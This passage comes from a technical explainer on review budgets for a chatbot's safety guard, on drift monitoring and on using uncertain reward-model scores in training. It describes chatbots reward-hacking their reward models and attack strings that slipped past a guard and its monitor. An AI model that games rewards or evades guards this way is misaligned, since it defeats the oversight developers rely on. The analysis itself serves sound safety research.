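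Suppose reviewers finish a message in any given minute with probability $\mu$, and each waiting message costs $w$ per minute. If $b$ messages are waiting and no more arrive, adding one raises the total waiting cost by $w(b+1)/\mu$. With $w = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.5$ and 99 messages waiting, the increase is 2, which raises the cost of a review from 1 to 3. The review range in the guard example then narrows from 0.01–0.8 to 0.03–0.4, and with about 190 messages waiting, no review is worthwhile.

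An operator who changes the abstention threshold because the review queue is long should record the change. Otherwise, a busy day will look like a day with fewer doubtful messages.

The queue also determines what the system can learn from, because only reviewed messages get labels. If the threshold is too lenient, the operator won't get the labels that would show it. Suppose the true accuracy at some confidence level is 80%, but the first three reviewed answers are all correct. The estimated accuracy is then 100%, so the system stops sending such answers to review and the estimate is never corrected. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower limit on accuracy instead of the estimate. Over 50,000 messages, their formula gives a lower limit of about 1% after 3 correct answers out of 3, and about 88% after 100 out of 100.

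This works when most of the messages at a confidence level are unfamiliar, but it won't find a rare harm among thousands of correct verdicts at the same level. To find rare harms, the operator also needs to review a random sample of the messages that the guard allows.

### A daily review budget

Suppose a chatbot receives 200,000 messages a day, and ten reviewers can each check 180 a day. The costs are the same as before. "Saving" is the average cost of the best automatic action minus the cost of a review.

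| Group | Messages | Share harmful | Saving per review | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of allowed messages | About 192,000 | Unknown, probably tiny | About −1 | 200 |
| Guard score 0.05–0.2 | 700 | 10% | 3.5 | 700 |
| Unfamiliar, still suspicious after a stronger model's check | 200 | 4% | 3 | 200 |
| Guard score 0.2–0.8 | 300 | 40% | 2 | 300 |
| Guard score 0.01–0.05 | 5,000 | 2% | 1 | 300 |
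| Reserve for backlog and appeals | – | – | – | 100 |
| Total | | | | 1,800 |

The detector flagged 2,000 messages as unfamiliar, of which ten (0.5%) were harmful, too few to justify human review of all 2,000. The stronger model cleared 1,800 and sent the other 200 to human reviewers. Those 200 included eight of the ten harmful messages, which raised the harmful share to 4% and made human review worthwhile.

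The budget leaves 4,700 messages in the 0.01–0.05 group unreviewed, and about 94 of them are harmful. Chow's rule would send all 4,700 to a person. Each extra review there would save more than it costs, so these figures support hiring more reviewers.

The random sample loses money each day, but it measures misses that reviewers can't find in the other groups. If reviewers find nothing harmful in 200 messages, the true share of harmful messages could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If they find none for 30 days, the upper limit falls to 0.05%, which would still allow 96 misses a day.

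These savings assume that the chatbot waits for the reviewer's decision. Few users will wait an hour for an answer. A developer can give a temporary refusal, which has some of the drawbacks of a false alarm, or let the message through and review it later. A late review can't undo a harmful answer, so it mainly helps prevent later ones.

### Who reviews, and where the labels go

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models settling easy cases and people deciding hard ones, aided by model-written reasons that point to the relevant rules. These reasons should save reviewers time on ambiguous messages. They could mislead reviewers on unfamiliar ones, because a model that mistakes a forged notice for a real one will probably write a persuasive reason for allowing it. Reviewers of unfamiliar messages may do better to record their own verdict before reading the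 model's reasons, and they need access to outside facts.

Disagreement among several models can help sort cases. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) groups cases by whether the models reach the same verdict and whether they give similar reasons. This grouping was better at identifying messages on which human annotators disagree than measuring only how much the models disagreed. The paper does not test whether the grouping saves reviewers time or improves their decisions.

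A reviewer's verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is not enough to improve the guard. The form should have at least four outcomes:

- **A known harm that the guard failed to recognize.** The message joins the harmful examples for that category.
- **A new harm.** Someone writes a rule for it, and the developer collects more examples along with benign messages on the same topic.
- **Benign but unfamiliar.** The message joins the benign training examples and the detector's reference data, like the Swahili conversations in MOOD.
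- **Unclear under the current rules.** The message goes to whoever writes the policy, and stays out of the training data until they decide.

The developer should keep some examples from every group for testing. Because the rule selects which messages are reviewed, they are not representative of traffic. If reviewers check every message in one group and 1% of those in another, the developer should count each reviewed message from the second group 100 times as much as one from the first when estimating error rates. Skalse and colleagues use the same kind of weighting for their random queries. Retraining changes the guard's scores, so the developer must choose the thresholds again.

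### Noticing that abstention has drifted

A change in the share of messages sent to review is a warning sign that is easy to track. If 1% of 200,000 daily messages normally go to review, chance alone would rarely move the daily count more than about 130 from 2,000. Real traffic varies more than that, so an operator should compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks. It also helps to count separately by language, topic and reason for abstaining, because a rise in one group can cancel a fall in another. A drop matters as much as a rise, because a newly retrained guard may have become overconfident.

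The guard's scores can reveal a shift sooner. *Online Shift Detection* compares the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. It gave a valid alarm in 86.8% of 800 simulated shifts, after about 40 messages on average with the 100-score window. Those shifts were drastic, with traffic changing from entirely benign to mostly harmful. In a simulation of milder shifts, the same test detected most shifts only when about 20% of messages were of the new kind. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected a shift when only 4% of messages were of the new kind, but took about 930 messages to do so. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on varied benign traffic, unless the threshold was set using similar traffic.

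None of these methods would detect the forged polling notice. When attack strings caused the DeBERTa guard to score harmful messages as safe, the monitor on that guard's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Random audits and user complaints can still reveal such messages, because neither depends on the guard's score.

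## Using uncertain reward scores in training

A guard can hold a doubtful message until a person has read it, but waiting for human review would delay a training run too long. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a chatbot on about 20,000 prompts with four responses each, which required roughly 117,000 comparisons between responses. Ten reviewers who each check 180 items a day would need 65 days to check them all. The developer therefore needs an estimate of each score's uncertainty and an automatic rule for using it. The rule can lower doubtful scores, steer the chatbot away from text that receives them, send the responses to a stronger judge, or drop the responses.

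### Label noise and lack of data

A pair of responses, like a message to a safety classifier, can be ambiguous or unfamiliar. Researchers call ambiguity label noise or aleatoric uncertainty, and they call unfamiliarity lack of data or epistemic uncertainty. If a reward model gives two responses equal scores because annotators split evenly on similar pairs, the gap of zero is correct and a training run can use it. If the scores are equal only because the reward model's training data had no similar pairs, the true gap could be large in either direction, and more labels would help.

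A preference probability of 0.5 can't distinguish evenly split opinion from uncertainty about the preference. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) outputs a mean preference $\mu$ and a confidence $\tau$, which define a distribution over the true preference probability, $\text{Beta}(\mu\tau, (1-\mu)\tau)$. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 100$, the standard deviation is 0.05, which indicates fairly high confidence that opinion is evenly split. With the same mean and $\tau = 2$, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

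The loss doesn't train the confidence $\tau$ to fall on unfamiliar text, though. With a uniform prior, the ideal confidence for each training pair is $\tau = 2 + N/\lambda$, where $N$ is the number of example preferences in the model's input and $\lambda$ is a penalty weight. This value is the same for common and rare kinds of pairs. Any drop in confidence far from the training data would have to come from how the network extrapolates.

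### Ensembles, Laplace approximations and SNGP

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same task with different random seeds. The average of their scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation measures its uncertainty. The models should agree on a score that the data determine, but they may disagree when the data leave it undefined.

The free constant in reward models can ruin this estimate. Suppose one member scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11. Both score the first response one point higher, but the standard deviation of each response's score across the two members is 7.1. To fix the level, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small multiple of $(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2$ to the loss for each training pair. This pulls the two scores toward a sum of zero, which would turn both members' scores into 0.5 and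 −0.5. Alternatively, a developer can measure how much the members disagree about the gap between two responses' scores.

Running five full reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a lighter ensemble, in which three small output layers share one language model, and reports less overoptimization than with a single reward model. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), another comparison found that ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights throughout the network, work better than ensembles of output layers. This makes sense because output layers on a shared network all receive the same features, which limits how much their scores can differ.

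A Laplace approximation needs only one reward model. It takes the weights that best fit the training pairs and estimates how far they could move before the fit got noticeably worse. If the score is a weighted sum of the entries of the model's internal vector $z$, the version in *RewardUQ* is

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} (z_w - z_l)(z_w - z_l)^\top, \qquad u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

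Here $z_w$ and $z_l$ belong to the chosen and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a prior that favors small weights. The full approximation also counts pairs with close scores more heavily, but *RewardUQ* omits this weighting to save computation.

Suppose $z$ has two entries, one for detail and one for headings. In 99 training pairs, the responses differ by 1 in detail and not at all in headings. With $\lambda = 1$, $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A response at (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and a page of headings at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. Headings correctly get the higher uncertainty, because no annotator's choice tested them. The formula also gives high uncertainty to features that vary only between prompts, since those cancel within every pair too. These features can't affect which response wins, so when comparing two responses it is better to replace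 $z$ with the difference between their vectors.

Xu and colleagues use SNGP, short for spectral-normalized Gaussian process, which is meant to make uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. Their reward model reads a prompt and two responses together and outputs the gap between them, so it has no free constant. SNGP changes it in three ways:

1. Spectral normalization limits how much some layers can distort distances, so that very different texts are less likely to end up with the same internal vector.
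2. A fixed random layer converts that vector into waves (cosines). Nearby vectors get similar values, and distant ones get nearly unrelated values.
3. After training, one more pass through the data computes a matrix like $H$ from these values. This gives each comparison an uncertainty $u$ of at least 1, and the model divides the gap by $u$.

A reward gap of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 when $u$ is 1. When $u$ is 1.5, the gap shrinks to 2 and the confidence to 0.88. Dividing the gap by $u$ never changes which response has the higher score, so the uncertainty only matters if training uses it.

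### Counting confident errors

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty: 20 output layers on a frozen language model, eight LoRA adapters, a Laplace approximation for the last layer, and Monte Carlo dropout, which scores each response 20 times with random parts of the network switched off. It does not test SNGP. Each method gives every response an interval, its score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. A prediction about which of two responses is better counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the prediction is confident if each interval extends 0.4 either way, but not if each extends 1.0.

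This divides the test pairs into four groups, of which the confident correct and confident wrong ones matter most. If $A$ is accuracy, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the shares of all pairs that are confident and correct or confident and wrong, the ranking score is

$$\frac{CT}{A + 0.2(1-A)} - \frac{CF}{(1-A) + 0.2A}.$$

If a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 40 of them confidently, and makes 4 confident errors, it scores 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37. With 12 confident errors and the same accuracy, it would score only 0.14. A separate measure checks whether the intervals are too narrow. It can't be used alone, because intervals wide enough to include every possible value would get a perfect score.

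The tests used three training sets and base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Laplace approximation did best in most settings, but the ensemble of output layers did better on one training set. Model size and initialization mattered most. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it was a general-purpose model. The gains from size shrank as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models' greater overconfidence.

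A developer choosing between methods should therefore probably work on getting a better starting model first. But all the final tests used RewardBench, whose pairs are fairly ordinary, and a model trained on 26 million pairs may do better simply because its training data included more pairs like them. The comparison also didn't include reinforcement learning, so the top-ranked method might not be the best once a chatbot is trained against it.

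### Penalizing uncertain scores

The simplest way to use the uncertainty is to subtract a multiple of it from the score. Suppose five reward models score responses A and B. The table shows two possible sets of scores for B.

| | A | B, members disagree | B, members share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 4.7, 4.8, 5.0, 5.2, 5.3 |
| Average | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
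| Uncertainty | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Average minus uncertainty | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Lowest score | 2.8 | 2 | 4.7 |

When the members disagree about B, the penalty makes A win by 2.8 to 2.5. B would still win if the developer subtracted only half the uncertainty, so the result depends on the size of the penalty. If B really deserves a 5, the penalty has made the worse response win.

When all five members make the same mistake about B, the ensemble's uncertainty is only 0.3 and B easily outscores A. The developer would have to subtract more than 20 times the uncertainty for A to score higher, and with a penalty that large, training would mostly reward agreement among the members. Using the lowest of the five members' scores instead doesn't help.

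Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first study of such penalties for chatbots, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They mislabeled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five members. They compared three rewards: the members' average score, their lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

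In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the two cautious rewards showed no overoptimization, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rewards reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. Preventing it with a single reward model took a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Coste and colleagues also found that, during reinforcement learning with noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the chatbot optimized their average but only about 20% under the variance penalty. Optimizing the average therefore pushes a chatbot toward text on which the members disagree. The smaller rise under the penalty is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the chatbot was trained to produce low variance and could do so by finding responses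 that the members score correctly or ones that they all overscore.

### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the errors of ensemble members overlap. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. They differed on unfamiliar data, mainly according to their pretraining seed. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

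An ensemble of separately pretrained reward models should therefore catch more errors, and it did. In best-of-n selection, the summaries it chose beat the original chatbot's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Few developers can afford to pretrain five language models for this purpose.

Even these ensembles failed in reinforcement learning. The share of chatbot answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its members. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the source. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, perhaps because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

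These failures don't all have the same cause. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, so the ensemble members all learned a real tendency but greatly exaggerated it. Lists were equally common among chosen and rejected answers, so the members' preference for lists may come from something the labels left undefined. Using different seeds didn't make the members disagree about length or lists. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way.

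Eisenstein and colleagues reached more negative conclusions than Coste and colleagues. Coste and colleagues used a gold model for both the labels and the final scores, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and looked for specific changes in the text. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that a judge trained on the same preferences as the ensemble detected less reward hacking than a separate language model did.

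### Keeping the chatbot near the reward data

A developer can also discourage unfamiliar text without relying on the reward model's uncertainty. A KL penalty keeps the chatbot's responses close to those of the starting model, but the reward model may not have been trained on similar responses. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead keep the chatbot close to the responses in the reward model's training set (*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*).

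Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in those responses. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ a possible next token, it gives the token a probability $\beta(a \mid s)$. The token counts as supported if this probability is above a tiny threshold $\epsilon$. Reinforcement learning also estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after choosing a token, and the method changes it to

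$$Q_\beta(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{the usual estimate} & \text{if } \beta(a \mid s) > \epsilon,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. An unsupported token gets this value however highly the reward model scores the finished response. The chatbot learns to avoid such tokens, and once it has, the values of supported tokens are the same as in ordinary training. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty, by contrast, also lowers the scores of familiar responses a little.

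To check whether support matters, Dai and colleagues compared responses generated during training with the starting chatbot's responses. The reward model agreed with a larger gold model on 75.9% of pairs with only supported tokens and 58.1% of pairs with at least one unsupported token. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference. Unsupported tokens became more common as training went on, so responses containing them tended to come from later in training, when the chatbot had had more opportunity to learn to exploit the reward model. Longer responses are also more likely to contain an unsupported token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token responses contain at least one, compared with about 39% of 500-token responses.

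In training runs with three sizes of reward model, the gold score kept rising under this method. Most of the alternatives, including a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, overoptimized. The number of unsupported tokens rose sharply in those runs but stayed low under this method, which also let the chatbot move further from its starting point without harm.

All this evidence comes from a gold model rather than people. Dai and colleagues also point out that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response, and that the method can't correct a reward model that is wrong about familiar text. Checking one token at a time is also likely to work poorly on repetitive text, such as the output in the experiment by Kwa and colleagues, where the chatbot ended up repeating "the". After a few repetitions, a language model often assigns a fairly high probability to another, so most of such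 a response might count as supported.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Penalties and constraints both steer training away from unfamiliar responses, including good ones. Xu and colleagues try to identify the good ones by sending a comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, when its SNGP uncertainty $u$ is above a threshold. They then use DeepSeek-R1's verdict instead of the reward model's score gap. They choose which comparisons to send based on $u$, not on how close the two responses' scores are, because a stronger judge can make up for missing data but can't settle a question on which people disagree.

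The reward model had 8 billion parameters and only 6,766 training pairs. To see whether the uncertainty was useful, the researchers compared it with sending the same number of pairs at random. On RM-Bench, the accuracies were as follows:

| Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
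| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs gave 69% of the improvement available from judging everything, compared with 45% for random pairs.

The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing routing rules at equal numbers of calls overstates the advantage of routing by uncertainty. On RewardBench, routing 24% of pairs to the judge by uncertainty took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy. Routing 43% of pairs at random took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. Uncertainty routing was therefore 1.5 points better at equal time, compared with 2.4 points at equal numbers of calls.

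The effect on the finished chatbot was small. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions, was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge received the 18% most uncertain comparisons, and 28.5% when it received about as many random ones. When the judge received about 6% of comparisons, chosen at random, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than with no judge. More accurate verdicts shouldn't make a chatbot worse, so results may vary by a point or two between runs.

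Another possibility is that the judge's verdicts outweigh the reward model's when the two are combined. The training algorithm rates each response by its average gap to the other three. If the judge's "better" stands for a probability of 0.99, it counts as a gap of 4.6. If the reward model gives a response gaps of 1.0 and 0.5 over two of the others, and the judge calls it better than the third, its average is 2.0, mostly because of the judge. That is reasonable if the judge is right, but if it is confident and wrong about an unfamiliar response, it would do more damage than the reward model it replaced.

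### Dropping doubtful responses

Filtering is the option that takes the least work. It leaves out of training any response or comparison whose uncertainty is too high, so a large overestimate of reward can't affect the chatbot if the uncertainty estimate flags it. *RewardUQ* lists filtering alongside penalties as a common use of uncertain rewards.

Filtering out responses with uncertain reward scores leaves a sample that is no longer representative. Suppose a run has 500 chat responses and 500 coding responses, and the filter drops 10% of the chat responses and 60% of the coding responses. Coding's share falls from 50% to 31%, so the chatbot trains less on the subject where its reward model is weakest. Xu and colleagues' results suggest this would happen in practice. Sending the most uncertain 44% of RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83.5% in mathematics and from 54.2%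 to 78.3% in code. At least 24% of the pairs in each subject must therefore have been both uncertain and wrongly ranked. A filter would have removed those errors without replacing them with correct verdicts.

A developer can restore the balance between subjects by counting each remaining coding response 2.5 times and each chat response 1.1 times, but this doesn't restore the mix of responses within each subject. If the filter dropped unusual solutions to coding problems, including correct ones, reweighting only gives more weight to the conventional solutions that remain. A filter based on annotators' disagreement would cause the same problem for controversial subjects.

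Filtering out a response also doesn't directly make it less likely, as a penalty would, so the chatbot may keep producing similar ones. The developer should record what share of responses the filter drops in each subject at each stage of training. A rising share would mean that the chatbot is producing more text that its reward model can't score reliably.

### Close to the training data and still uncertain

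Behavior-supported training assumes that a reward model is more reliable near its training data. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report a case in which nearness to the training data did not go with agreement among reward models. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter chatbot directly on preference pairs, varying how strongly a setting held each version near the chatbot's original behavior. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems, using rewards from an ensemble of three smaller reward models.

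The version whose responses lay closest to the center of the reward models' training data produced the most disagreement among those models. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the responses' distance from that center, measured by the angle between internal vectors, fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, while disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09.

The paper's larger claim, that cautious early training makes later reward hacking worse, has weak support. It measures hacking as the amount by which reward exceeds accuracy, with each scaled relative to its starting value. That gap was negative for most of training, which is the reverse of hacking, but the total counts only the moments when it was positive. The paper also tested only three settings, all from one model family, and three results fall in a particular order one time in six by chance. The introduction and conclusion attribute the hacking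 to responses that are *further* from the reward data, which contradicts the paper's measurement.

The finding about distance is more useful, even as a single example, because it could arise in simple ways. First, the center of a dataset may be empty. If half the training responses lie at 0 on some scale and half at 10, a response at 5 is exactly at the center but 5 units from the nearest example. Using distance to the nearest training responses would avoid this error. Second, nearby examples may not show how to score a response, either because their labels conflict or because both responses in each pair shared the property that matters.

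Distance alone can therefore pass a response that the reward model has no good basis for scoring. Disagreement alone can pass one that every member overscores. A developer who measures both can treat the four combinations differently:

| Distance from reward data | Disagreement | Likely situation | Reasonable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | The data probably support the score, unless the labels reward the wrong thing | Use the score |
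| Small | High | Conflicting labels, or a property the labels never tested | Send to a stronger judge, and collect labels if it is unsure |
| Large | High | Lack of data that the ensemble has noticed | Penalize, or send to a stronger judge |
| Large | Low | Correct extrapolation, or an error that all the members share | Send to a judge from another developer, and don't treat agreement as evidence |

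The last row matters most in reinforcement learning, because those responses end up with the highest rewards when disagreement is penalized. Before relying on the table, the developer should have the reference judge grade a few hundred responses from each row, including some from late in training. If the reward model is as accurate in the last row as in the first, distance is a poor guide to its accuracy, and using distance to constrain the chatbot would only lose good responses.
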